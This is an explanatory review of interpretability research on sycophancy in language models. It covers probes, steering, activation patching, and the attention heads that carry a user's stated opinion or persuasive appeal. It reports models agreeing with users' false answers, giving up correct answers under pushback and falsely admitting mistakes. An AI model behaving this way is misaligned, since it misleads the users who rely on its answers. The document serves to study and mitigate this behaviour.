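# Internal separation of sycophancy from truthfulness in language models

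## What sycophancy and truthfulness mean, and how they are measured inside a model

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to side with or flatter the user instead of giving a correct or candid answer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. A model asked only what 18 − 12 is answers 6, but it may answer 5 if the user first says he believes the answer is 5.

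The sum and the network's weights are the same in both cases, and only the remark is new. While the model answers 5, its activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt) might still contain a sign that 5 is wrong, or the remark might have altered the computation so that no such sign is left. How to repair the behaviour depends on which of these happens. If the sign survives, it may be enough to weaken the opinion's influence on the answer without changing the model's representation of truth. If it does not, the repair has to change how a claim in the prompt affects what the model treats as true, and the model presumably uses the same mechanism when users are right.

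### Behaviours that share a name

Vennemeyer and colleagues define agreement by comparing the user's claim, the model's answer and the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is 6. Agreement is sycophantic if the user believes 5 and the model answers 5, and genuine if the user believes 6 and the model answers 6. The two look alike because the model repeats the user's number in both cases, which is why researchers look inside the model.

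Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, whatever answer the model gives. A model can call the user brilliant whether it gets a subtraction right or wrong. Praise has no correct value to check against, so Vennemeyer and colleagues deliberately made theirs excessive. The user in their prompts is a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, so calling the user brilliant for a subtraction is excessive.

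Opinion agreement means siding with the user on a contested question that has no factual answer. It therefore cannot by itself show sycophancy overriding a truth signal, but it is a useful comparison. The terms are easy to confuse because some authors use "opinion sycophancy" for agreement with a factual error, which others call factual sycophancy.

Researchers also use the word "sycophancy" for behaviours beyond these. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted them by whether the model bends towards the user's position or towards the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Open agreement with a checkable error appears in 44 of the papers, and implicit deference to the user's abilities appears in one. They also surveyed 106 researchers, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant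 problem. The researchers disagreed about what it is, however. When they rated 24 behaviours, the reliability of a single rater was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They rated switching from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back as the most sycophantic, so work on factual agreement studies the least disputed form of sycophancy. Its results should not be assumed to hold for flattery, because Ye and colleagues cite a benchmark of factual rebuttals that ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model and a benchmark of social validation that ranks it as the least.

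Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, credit the 2022 evaluations by Ethan Perez and colleagues with showing that sycophancy grows with model size and appears under different kinds of training. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that models that had correctly rejected false statements tended to accept them once the user endorsed them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five commercial and open assistants on four free-form tasks. A wrong suggestion from the user, even a hesitant one, cut accuracy by up to 27%, and Claude 1.3, when challenged, admitted to mistakes it had not made on 98% of questions. They suspected the training data, because a match with the user's views was among the better predictors of which response human raters preferred. Later work complicates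 that explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that preferred responses are only somewhat more validating on average, often where agreement is appropriate. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found deference to a claim in the prompt in every base model they tested, before any post-training to make it an assistant.

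### Accuracy, honesty and what a model "knows"

A wrong answer can come from ignorance, so experimenters need to distinguish what a model believes from what it outputs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as a match between the model's belief and the facts, and honesty as a match between its statement and its belief. A model is honest but inaccurate if it names the wrong capital for Australia because it believes that answer, and accurate but dishonest if it represents 18 − 12 as 6 but outputs 5. Across 27 models of that period, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60).

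The words "honesty" and "lying" suggest intent, which most experiments inside models neither support nor need. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) uses "lying" only for a signal in the activations that separates true from false assertions, and disclaims any implication of knowledge or intent, despite the word "Know" in the title.

A model's beliefs are harder to measure than its accuracy. Ren and colleagues ask the model each question three times without pressure, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" if the replies conflict. Vennemeyer and colleagues use a stricter numerical filter. They count an item as known only if, under a neutral prompt, the correct answer is at least about 2.7 times as probable as its nearest rival and appears in at least 80% of 50 random samples. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) justifies such filters on the grounds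 that a model may agree with a false claim out of ignorance rather than deference if it never knew the fact.

The filter guards well against that confusion but establishes very little else, and Vennemeyer and colleagues themselves deny that it is a philosophical definition of knowledge. Its main weakness is that the neutral answer comes from a different run of the network. That run shows what the model would have answered without the user's remark, but not what the model represents after processing it. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that announced new evidence, because such prompts might change the belief they wanted to test. A user who states that the answer is 5 has also supplied some evidence, however weak. Researchers therefore still need to prove that a model that answered 6 when asked plainly still represents 6 while answering 5.

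*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling a model's internal state a belief. The state should be accurate on facts the model ought to have learned; coherent, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite values; uniform, so that it works across subjects such as cities and arithmetic; and used by the model in producing its output. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. The paper describes a method for reading truth from activations that was over 80% accurate on plain factual sentences. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to the data, which shows that it had not been detecting truth.

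### Three accounts of a false agreement

Suppose a model passes the knowledge filter on 18 − 12 but then answers 5 to the user who believes 5. Pandey contrasts two explanations. Under *blind agreement*, the model has learned to agree with users without distinguishing their errors from their correct claims, so nothing in the network marks 5 as wrong. Under *override* (Pandey's phrase is "registered-but-overridden"), the network marks 5 as wrong, much as it would mark any false statement, but later components produce agreement anyway.

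Another possibility is *revision*, in which the network treats the user's remark as information and the remark changes the answer it computes. The network arrives at 5, or at least never settles on 6, so there is no contrary answer to override. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) defend a view of this general kind in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They use "in-context updating" to mean revising an answer in light of information in the prompt, whoever supplies it. A model should do this when a reference work corrects it. On their view, sycophancy is the same process with too much weight given to a bare assertion. Despite its title, Wang and colleagues' paper gives revision some support. It reports that when a user's opinion is present, a Llama model with eight billion parameters "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer".

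These accounts make different predictions. If blind agreement is right, a measurement inside the network should fail to distinguish false claims from true ones while the model is agreeing with them. If override is right, the measurement should succeed, and blocking the path from the opinion to the answer should bring back the 6. If revision is right, the signal that the answer depends on should change along with the answer, and a claim from a textbook or a search tool should change both too. The model's initial confidence also matters under revision, which is one reason to separate that confidence from how far a claim moves the answer, as Yao and colleagues do.

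More than one account may well apply. A network might register an error in its middle layers and lose that signal in later ones, or it might override its original judgment on simple sums but revise it on obscure facts. The flipped answer cannot settle the matter, since all three accounts predict it. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about their own view, noting that agreement does not imply that the model has come to judge the user's answer correct.

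### The path from the remark to the answer

The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to these vectors. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Writing h for that total, one layer performs two additions:

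h′ = h + Attention(h)
h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each component first rescales its input, a step the formulas leave out. The attention part consists of heads, each of which copies information from earlier token positions into the current one. The MLP, a small conventional neural network, works on each position separately. Pandey's models each have between 208 and 5,120 attention heads in total.

Herrmann and Levinstein stress that the model predicts the next token only from the final vector at the last position. The user's "5" is at an earlier position, so it can affect the answer only if attention heads carry it forward, directly or through positions in between. Opinion registration is the step where the model writes the user's stated view into the last position. Answer retrieval is the later step where it writes a candidate answer there in a form ready for output. An intervention might target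 either step.

### Reading a direction and changing it

Many of the results concern a direction, a vector in the space of activations along which some property varies. The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Collect activations on a set D⁺ of examples with the property and a set D⁻ without it, and subtract the averages:

w = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x⁻)

The vector w is a truth direction if D⁺ contains true statements and D⁻ contains false ones, and a direction for sycophantic agreement if D⁺ contains sycophantic agreements and D⁻ contains other responses.

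In a simplified example, a network's residual stream has two numbers instead of thousands. Two true statements produce the activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two false ones produce (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) for the true statements and (1, 1) for the false ones. Subtracting the false average from the true one gives w = (3, 4).

*Reading* the direction means multiplying an activation by w entry by entry and adding up the products. The true statements score 33 and 31, and the false ones 8 and 6. A new statement at (2, 1) scores 10, which puts it with the false ones. A simple classifier that reads a property from activations this way is called a probe. Researchers often train probes by logistic regression instead of subtracting averages. They usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.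 Here the true statement scores higher in all four pairs of a true and a false statement, so the AUROC is 1. If the false statement with score 8 had scored 32, three of the four pairs would be in the right order and the AUROC would be 0.75.

*Steering* means adding a multiple of the direction w to the activation h while the model runs: h′ = h + αw. With α = 1, the activation (2, 1) becomes (5, 5) and its score rises from 10 to 35, so the false statement is now classified as true. If the model's output also changes, the intervention has had a causal effect.

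*Projecting out* the direction means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it, which is (h·w / w·w) w. For (2, 1), that part is 0.4 times (3, 4), and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. The true statement at (5, 4) becomes (1.28, −0.96), which also scores 0, so nothing along w separates true from false any more. Projecting out is one form of ablation, the removal of a component or a direction. The other common forms set a component's output to zero or to its average.

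Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. If agreement with the user lies along (4, −3), its cosine with the truth direction w is 0, and adding it to (2, 1) gives (6, −2), which leaves the truth score at 10. If agreement lay along (4, 3) instead, the cosine would be 0.96, and adding it would raise the truth score to 34. The cosine is only a first indication of whether one can reduce agreement without affecting truth, because later layers can combine what is separate at an earlier one.

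The position of the reading also matters. Pandey reads at the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered. Vennemeyer and colleagues read at the end of the response, after the answer has been given. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, they found an average AUROC of 0.98 at that final token and 0.62 two tokens earlier. A high score at the end of a response shows that the network can distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement once the response is complete, but not whether it could do so before it produced the answer.

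### Following the answer through the layers

The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last, converting the residual stream there into scores for the possible next tokens. Applying it to the plain and the opinionated version of a question can locate the layer at which the 5 overtakes the 6, or show that the 6 never had the highest score. However, a layer can hold information in a form that the final conversion does not pick up, so the network may still represent the 6 even when the lens does not show it.

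Activation patching tests causation by running the model on two prompts and copying activations from one run into the other. For sycophancy, the clean prompt can be the plain question and the corrupted prompt the same question with the user's remark. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two uses. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests sufficiency. If the answer changes from 5 back to 6, that activation was enough to restore it. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests necessity. If the answer is no longer 6, the model needed the original activation. An activation may pass one test and fail the other, especially where several components do the same job. Pandey finds this in the largest models, where patching a set of heads restores the clean behaviour but removing the set does not have the expected effect. An ablation without the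 expected effect is therefore only weak evidence that the model does not use a component.

### Readable is not the same as used

Override requires a signal that the claim is false. Probes are good at finding such signals, but a probe can also succeed on information the model does not use. In the two-number network, suppose the later layers compute the answer from 4h₁ − 3h₂ alone. That quantity is 5 at (2, 1) and still 5 after steering along w to (5, 5). The probe detects truth with an AUROC of 1, and steering more than triples its reading, but the answer does not change.

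Probes can read information from a real network that the network may not use, and this happens often enough to be a concern. In the synthetic tests of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes extracted a property with high accuracy even though the task did not require it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a signal in Google's Gemma for whether an earlier gain or loss counted as final. The signal could be read linearly and generalised to new prompts, but steering along it did not reliably control the model's choices about risk. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, urges care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

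Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a truth probe reads and what drives a model's answers. They studied a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer deceptively, and broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained for that purpose. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Part of what the probe read therefore did drive the answer, but most of its heavily weighted features were not among those that affected the answer most. The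 flips also did not make the model more truthful. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and 4 from False to True, regardless of whether the statements were true.

A truth direction's readings can also reverse over a conversation, which makes revision harder to interpret. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction on general questions and followed it through role-play conversations in Gemma 3. They had fitted it to hold even when the prompt told the model to give opposite answers. Its readings for general science facts stayed roughly the same, but on questions about the topic of the conversation, false answers came to read as factual and true ones as non-factual. If a probe reads the user's 5 as true after the user has argued for it, that reading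 alone cannot show whether the model's verdict has changed or the direction has stopped tracking truth in that context.

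## How a stated opinion changes the answer, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a four-option question whose correct answer is (C) and adds, "I believe the answer is (B)." The model produces its letter from the vector at the last position of the prompt, so for the remark to change the answer, it must start changing that vector at some layer. Researchers can track both letters through the layers to see where B gets ahead of C, then exchange activations between runs to find which components put B ahead.

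### Seven models and a wrong opinion

Wang and colleagues did this with MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 academic subjects. Before each question they put a sentence like "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option picked at random. They tested seven models, most with about seven or eight billion parameters. On average, the models gave the user's wrong answer to 63.7% of the questions, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

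Those rates overstate sycophantic agreement in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues counted every question, including those a model gets wrong even without an opinion in the prompt. A model guessing at random would also pick the user's option a quarter of the time.

To see where the preference changes, they applied the logit lens at every layer and read off scores, called logits, for the four letters. They then rescaled the scores within each layer. For an option x, the Decision Score is

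DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min + ε)

where l_x is the option's logit, l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the logits for A, B, C and D are 1, 4, 6 and 2, then C scores 1 and B scores 0.6. The score shows how the options rank at a layer but not how strong the preference is, because logits of 1.00, 1.03, 1.05 and 1.01 give C and B the same two scores.

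In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the runs on the plain and opinionated prompts look alike through the first ten layers, with neither the correct letter nor the user's letter clearly ahead. They separate at around layers 16 to 19, where the plain run moves towards the correct letter and the opinionated run towards the user's, which is dominant by about layer 19. The correct letter is not clearly ahead at any earlier layer of the opinionated run.

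Wang and colleagues also measured how far apart the two runs were overall, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's next-token distributions P (plain) and Q (opinionated):

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

This divergence stays close to zero until the late layers and then rises steeply. They infer two stages, a shift in the preferred answer followed by a deeper change in the model's representations. The inference is doubtful because both measures come from the logit lens, which tends to give flat distributions in earlier layers. Two flat distributions cannot diverge much, even if they rank the four answer letters differently. The later peak may only mean that the model's predictions have become sharper by then.

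### A causal test at the last layer

Wang and colleagues then patched activations in both directions. Copying the plain run's activation into the opinionated run cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47% on plain prompts. They conclude that late-layer representations cause sycophancy.

However, Wang and colleagues chose the layer where the divergence peaks, which they give as 32 for Llama (elsewhere in the text they put the peak at around 23). Layer 32 is the model's last, followed only by the conversion of the final vector into scores, so replacing the vector there amounts to replacing the answer. Llama agrees with 46% to 49% of wrong opinions when users introduce themselves, so an induced rate of 47% is about what one would expect if the patch simply copied the other run's answer. In their Qwen model they patched layer 27 of 28, which has nearly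 the same problem, and they kept the same layers in the version published in 2026. The test confirms that the final vector determines the output, but it provides very little evidence about where the opinion begins to take effect.

### Who holds the opinion

In other prompts, users described themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts. Wang and colleagues report that this made a difference of no more than 4.4% in any model, and conclude that models do not encode expertise. But their detailed results show larger differences. Pythia's agreement rate rises from 51.3% with beginners to 58.5% with experts. When the prompt describes the opinion-holder in the third person, Llama's rises from 23.9% with beginners to 37.6% with intermediates. Other models move the opposite way, so greater stated expertise does not consistently increase agreement, but it is too strong to say that it has no effect.

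The internal evidence for that conclusion is also weak. At layer 32 of Llama, the average activations for the three levels of expertise point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.997. But layer 32 is the last layer, which mostly reflects the answer the model is about to give, and the three kinds of prompt lead to similar answers. Activations in earlier layers could still differ between a novice and a professor. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) points out that the expertise labels also often concerned a different subject from the question. It tested medical titles on medical questions and found a large effect of rank.

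Grammatical person had a more consistent effect. All seven models agreed more often with "I believe" than with "they believe" at every level of expertise, by 13.6% on average. In Llama, the two kinds of prompt have similar effects until about layer 24, after which the first-person version diverges further from the plain run. This happens after the user's letter has become the leading answer, so the divergence probably reflects the size of the effect more than its origin.

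### Separating the opinion from the answer

Experiments from September 2026 included interventions at earlier layers, which Wang and colleagues' test lacked. The experimenters used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They started with 2,476 MMLU questions in science, medicine and engineering and screened them much more strictly than Wang and colleagues had. They kept a question for a model only if it answered correctly when no opinion was stated and still chose the correct text after they swapped the options' letters or texts. At least one of the three possible wrong opinions flipped Llama's answer on 32.8% of the questions it passed. That is well below the rates in Wang and colleagues' experiments, even though each question had three chances to flip.

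They compared three runs of the same question:

| Run | Prompt | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Correct text at (C), no opinion | C |
| Deceptive | Correct text at (C), user believes (B) | B |
| Label-swapped | Correct text moved to (B), no opinion | B |

The label-swapped run is the control, in which the model also answers B, but because B is correct. Any difference between the plain run and the label-swapped run has to do with finding the answer. Any difference between the label-swapped run and the deceptive run has to do with the opinion.

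The experimenters copied the vector at the last position from the plain run into one of the other two runs, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved back towards C. Let d be the logit of C minus the logit of B. The normalized logit difference is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

(d_patched − d_unpatched) / (d_plain − d_unpatched)

It is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the plain run's preference. If d is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the deceptive run, and patching brings d to 1, the patch has closed half the gap.

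Patching into the label-swapped run shows when the vector starts to contain an answer. If the plain run's vector already encodes the letter C at some layer, patching it in should shift the label-swapped run toward C. In Llama, the median effect stays below 0.1 through layer 16 and then climbs above 0.66 within two layers. The same jump comes after layer 17 in Mistral and after layer 27 in Gemma. The logit lens shows the same timing. At those three layers, the correct letter has a probability of 0.23, 0.31 and 0.21 in the plain run, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, and one layer later it passes 0.4 in every model.

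Patching into the deceptive run has an effect at earlier layers, beginning to restore the correct answer from about layer 12 in Llama. Before that, the patch does little because the opinion has not yet reached the last position, and later attention heads still copy it there from the user's sentence. From about layer 12, the patch removes what the vector has already picked up. Between about layers 12 and 16, the last position therefore carries the user's opinion but no answer letter, which the model starts to retrieve at layer 17.

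### Opinion heads and retrieval heads

Different attention heads do these two jobs. The experimenters patched each head separately and compared its effect in the deceptive run with its effect in the label-swapped run. Among Llama's late heads, from layer 17 on, the two effects correlate at 0.85. Late heads that matter for a false opinion also matter when only the letter of the right answer has changed, so they are general-purpose retrieval heads. Among the early heads, the correlation is only 0.26. Some early heads have a large effect when there is an opinion and very little otherwise, and the experimenters call these opinion heads.

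Few attention heads carry the user's stated opinion. The experimenters replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without the opinion, adding one head at a time, on questions where the model was sycophantic every time. In Llama, replacing the outputs of four of the 1,024 heads reduced sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. In the other two models, the opinion was spread across more heads.

| Model | Sycophancy after patching opinion heads | Largest gain in accuracy under a false opinion from removing one head | Largest loss of plain accuracy from removing one head |
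|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

For the last two columns, the experimenters ablated heads by setting their output to zero. This removes everything a head does, whereas patching changes only the part of its output that the opinion had changed. A head that carries much of the opinion can therefore still be a poor candidate for removal. The table gives the best and worst results over all opinion heads in each model, so the gain and the loss need not come from the same head. Removing several heads together reduced sycophancy substantially and left factual accuracy largely intact. The experimenters chose the order of removal using each head's results on accuracy with and without an opinion, which makes a good result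 more likely, but the small losses in accuracy suggest that the model barely needs these heads to answer plain questions.

### What the opinion heads carry

An opinion head could simply be copying, making "B" more likely because "B" appears in the prompt. To rule this out, the experimenters replaced the letter with a description that shared no content words with the option. For hydrogen, the user said they believed the answer was "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". The effects of Llama's early heads correlated at 0.86 with those in the original setting, and eight of the ten strongest heads were the same. Eight of the ten also recurred when the user stated the opinion in a second turn, after the model had already answered correctly (correlation 0.73). The same early heads carried the opinion in free-form trivia questions too, where there are no letters to copy.

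None of the leading opinion heads in the three models met both of the usual criteria for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it.

Probes can read the user's preferred option from the output of opinion heads, although the logit lens does not yet find an answer there. The heads might carry the answer in an unfamiliar form, or they might carry a reference, such as "the option the user named", that later layers have to resolve. The experimenters tested this by moving a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one, each with its own false opinion. An answer should still have its effect after the move, while a reference should lose most of its meaning because the new prompt contains nothing for it to refer to. Outputs from retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer much more likely in the second prompt. Outputs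 from opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. The opinion heads therefore appear to carry mainly a reference, which the retrieval heads turn into an answer.

Most of this is present before post-training. Seven of the ten strongest early heads are the same in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, though their effects are weaker there.

### Why "Are you sure?" works differently

A user can also make a model abandon a correct answer without proposing another. "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" names no option for a pointer to refer to, and the experimenters found that mostly different heads produce the change. The effects of Llama's early heads under this kind of pushback correlated at only 0.27 with their effects when the user named an answer, and only four of the ten strongest heads were the same.

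Some of the newly important heads had a negative score when the user named an answer, so they were not promoting agreement there. Under pushback, replacing their outputs with those from the first round made the original answer more likely again. Probes could also read the correct answer from several of these heads after the pushback. The experimenters infer that the heads suppress the original answer, so the model has to produce another. The patching result points towards suppression, but the probe result doesn't settle the question, because a probe can detect an answer in a head whether the head promotes or suppresses it.

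The evidence on pushback covers fewer models than the evidence on stated opinions. Pushback flipped Llama's answers to 38.6% of the screened questions and Mistral's to 10.7%, but Gemma's to only 0.8%. That left 12 usable examples for Gemma, so its attention heads were not analyzed.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of challenge in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Gemma gave up 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama gave up 51.7%. Probes trained on individual attention heads distinguished these reversals from cases where the model kept its answer, and the informative heads were a small group in the middle layers. In Gemma, the 32 most informative heads attended mainly to the later part of the conversation, which contained the user's doubt and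 the model's apology.

The apology complicates the interpretation, because a head that attends to "You are correct to question me" might be responding to a reversal that has already begun rather than causing it. Still, steering the heads lowered the reversal rate to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama, while steering along random directions in the same kind of component gave 45.1% and 42.7%. The heads therefore have some causal role, although Genadi and colleagues do not trace how the doubt reaches the heads or what the heads do to the first answer.

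### Persuasive text and rerouted attention

Users may argue for a wrong answer as well as state it. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked four models factual questions, each followed by a logical, emotional or credibility-based appeal for a wrong answer and then the answer options. They instructed the models to put accuracy ahead of agreeing with the user, but the models still answered wrongly in 34% to 63% of the cases they had answered correctly without an appeal.

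Sun and colleagues took cases where persuasion had worked and replaced each attention head's output with its output from the neutral run. In Llama-3-8B, restoring head 24 of layer 17 raised the probability of the correct option by 47.3 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the next best head. The other models also had one or two heads with much larger effects than the rest. Sun and colleagues call these decision heads.

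An attention head determines which positions to attend to and what to copy from them. Sun and colleagues separated the two by restoring only the head's attention pattern from the neutral run, while it still copied from the persuaded run. This alone recovered 42.1 of the 47.3 points. The decision head works much as it did before persuasion, but it attends to the wrong option. Its outputs fall into four clusters, roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron, and successful persuasion moves the output from one corner to another.

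What draws its attention is close to a single number at each option. If r_j is the vector at the end of option j, the attention score is approximately

score(j) ≈ a (u · r_j)

where u is a fixed direction and a is a positive factor shared by all four options. The option with the largest value of u · r_j gets the most attention. Sun and colleagues raised this value artificially for each option in turn, and the models then chose the favoured option 88% of the time in OLMo-2 and 90% in Qwen3, where the average without any effect would be 25%.

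Earlier heads, which read the persuasive passage, change the number, though this part of the account is less complete. Sun and colleagues selected eight such heads in each model and copied their outputs from a persuasive prompt into one that did not name the target. This reproduced 72% of the difference between the two prompts in Llama, but only 12% in Gemma-3.

The decision heads resemble the retrieval heads of the September experiments, and in the closely related Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 they begin at the same layer, 17. But Sun and colleagues find the persuasive signal at the answer options, while in the September experiments the opinion appears at the last position. The order of the prompt may explain much of this difference, since a remark can affect only the positions after it. Sun and colleagues put the appeal before the options, so it can change the options' vectors. In the multi-turn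 prompts of the September experiments, the opinion comes after the options and can act only at later positions. Testing the same sentence before and after the options would show whether one model can use either route, depending on the prompt.

The decision heads also help change a model's answer when new evidence justifies it, not only when the model gives in to a user. Sun and colleagues also gave the models ambiguous stories and then added a fact that settled the question. Llama's head 24 was again the most influential, and transferring its output produced the newly justified answer in 44.6% of cases. Removing such a head would therefore interfere with justified changes of answer. Opinion heads look like a better target, although the September experiments did not test whether removing them also makes a model ignore users who are right.

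### Is there an answer to override?

In Llama, the opinion is present at the last position from about layer 12, but no answer letter appears there until layer 17, so the search for an answer is already biased when the model retrieves one. This order does not fit well with Wang and colleagues' description of sycophancy as a "structural override of learned knowledge", which suggests that the model reaches the right answer first and the opinion then displaces it.

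Joswin and colleagues' results partly agree with this. They added a false hint from a physician to medical exam questions and found that the hinted letter stays ahead of the correct one from layer 17 onward in Llama-3.1-8B and from layer 28 onward in Gemma-2-9B. In the September experiments, the correct letter first becomes clearly visible at those same layers in a plain run. The wrong letter therefore seems to take the lead at about the layer where the model first favors any letter.

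Joswin and colleagues conclude instead that the hint actively erases the correct answer. They trained probes to read the correct letter from prompts without a hint, then applied them to prompts with one. On questions where the hint flipped Gemma's answer, probe accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after layer 28, far below the 0.25 expected from guessing. If the probes could read the correct letter before the hint took effect, an answer was present in a form that the logit lens did not detect, which would favour override.

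The low figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that has learned to detect the upcoming letter will predict the hinted letter once the model is about to output it, and so will nearly always be wrong. "Erasure" is also too broad a word, since these prompts put the hint after the question and the options. Every vector before the hint is the same with or without it, so any information about the answer computed at those positions is still there.

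The September experiments have a limitation too, because they could not detect whether the last position already held the meaning of the right answer without its letter. Swapping the labels changes the correct letter but not the correct text, so patching that position into the label-swapped run would make no difference if it held only the meaning. The logit lens would not show the meaning either, because the experimenters applied it to the four letters. The experiments establish that the opinion precedes the choice of a letter, but not that it precedes every trace of the answer.

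The word "override" fits pushback fairly well, because the model has already stated the right answer and certain heads seem to work against it. When the user states an opinion before the model has answered, "bias" is more accurate, at least for the choice of answer letter. The revision account would predict this, but override in Pandey's sense remains possible because it requires only that the network mark the user's claim as false. A network could do that without having selected its own answer, and some of the heads involved may also distinguish true from false statements elsewhere.

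The circuit of opinion and retrieval heads was found in models with seven to nine billion parameters that answered short factual questions after a single false opinion. Sun and colleagues extend only the later part of the circuit, and only to models with four to twelve billion parameters. In Pandey's largest models, the results of patching and removal did not match, which suggests that larger models may not depend on so few heads.

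## Whether the model still registers that the user is wrong

A network can carry a user's opinion forward while also marking it as false, but the experiments on opinion heads did not test for this. Pandey tested for it in twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. Pandey argues that the heads that respond to false statements in general also respond when a user asserts something false, and that these heads affect whether the model agrees.

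### Ranking heads by what they write

Pandey started from 400 trivia questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and split them so that no fact appeared in both main tasks. In the sycophancy task, the user says what they believe the answer is and asks, "Am I correct?" The belief is wrong in one set of prompts and right in the other. The factual task includes no user belief, only a question about whether a statement is true or false.

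Each head then gets a score for each task, which is the size of the difference between its average outputs on the two sets of prompts:

w = ‖W_O (v̄⁺ − v̄⁻)‖

Here v̄⁺ is the head's average output on prompts with a false claim, v̄⁻ is its average on prompts with a true one, and W_O is the matrix that converts the output into a contribution to the residual stream. A head scores high if what it writes at the last token depends on whether the claim is false. Pandey took the top K heads from each ranking, with K the square root of the total number of heads, rounded up. If the rankings were unrelated, their top K would share about one head.

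Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so K is 15, and 13 of the top 15 (87%) were the same in both tasks. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% in Microsoft's Phi-4 to Gemma's 87%, with a median of 67%. The overlap depends on judging correctness. When Pandey replaced Gemma's true/false task with another factual task that required judging correctness, 13 heads were again shared, but only five were shared when the replacement task didn't require it.

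The score measures how far a task shifts a head's output, but not in which direction. A head scores 5 on both tasks if one shifts its output by (3, −4) and the other by (−3, 4), the opposite direction. Pandey therefore also compared the shifts' directions in six models. The cosine similarity, averaged over the top 20 heads, ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, well below the 1 that identical directions would give. In five of the six models, at least one head had a negative similarity.

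A head's output can also change a lot without affecting the answer. In three smaller models, Pandey ranked the heads again by the effect of patching each one. The two tasks shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 of 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. That is still more than expected by chance, but a much weaker overlap than the 21 of 32 heads shared in Llama-3.1-8B when they are ranked by output size. Llama-3.1-8B is also the model in which the opinion heads are best understood.

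### From heads to connections

Two tasks could use the same heads but connect them differently. Pandey checked for this with path patching, which replaces a head's output along only one connection, such as to another head or to the final scores. Ordinary activation patching replaces the output for everything downstream of the head.

In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 such connections on the sycophancy task correlated at 0.993 with their effects on the factual task. Pandey added a task in which the prompt instructs the model to lie, and the correlations among the three tasks ranged from 0.973 to 0.996. In Phi-4, which comes from a different laboratory, the correlations ranged from 0.988 to 0.995. Connections from the shared heads in Phi-4 restored 90% to 102% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, while connections from other heads restored almost none of it.

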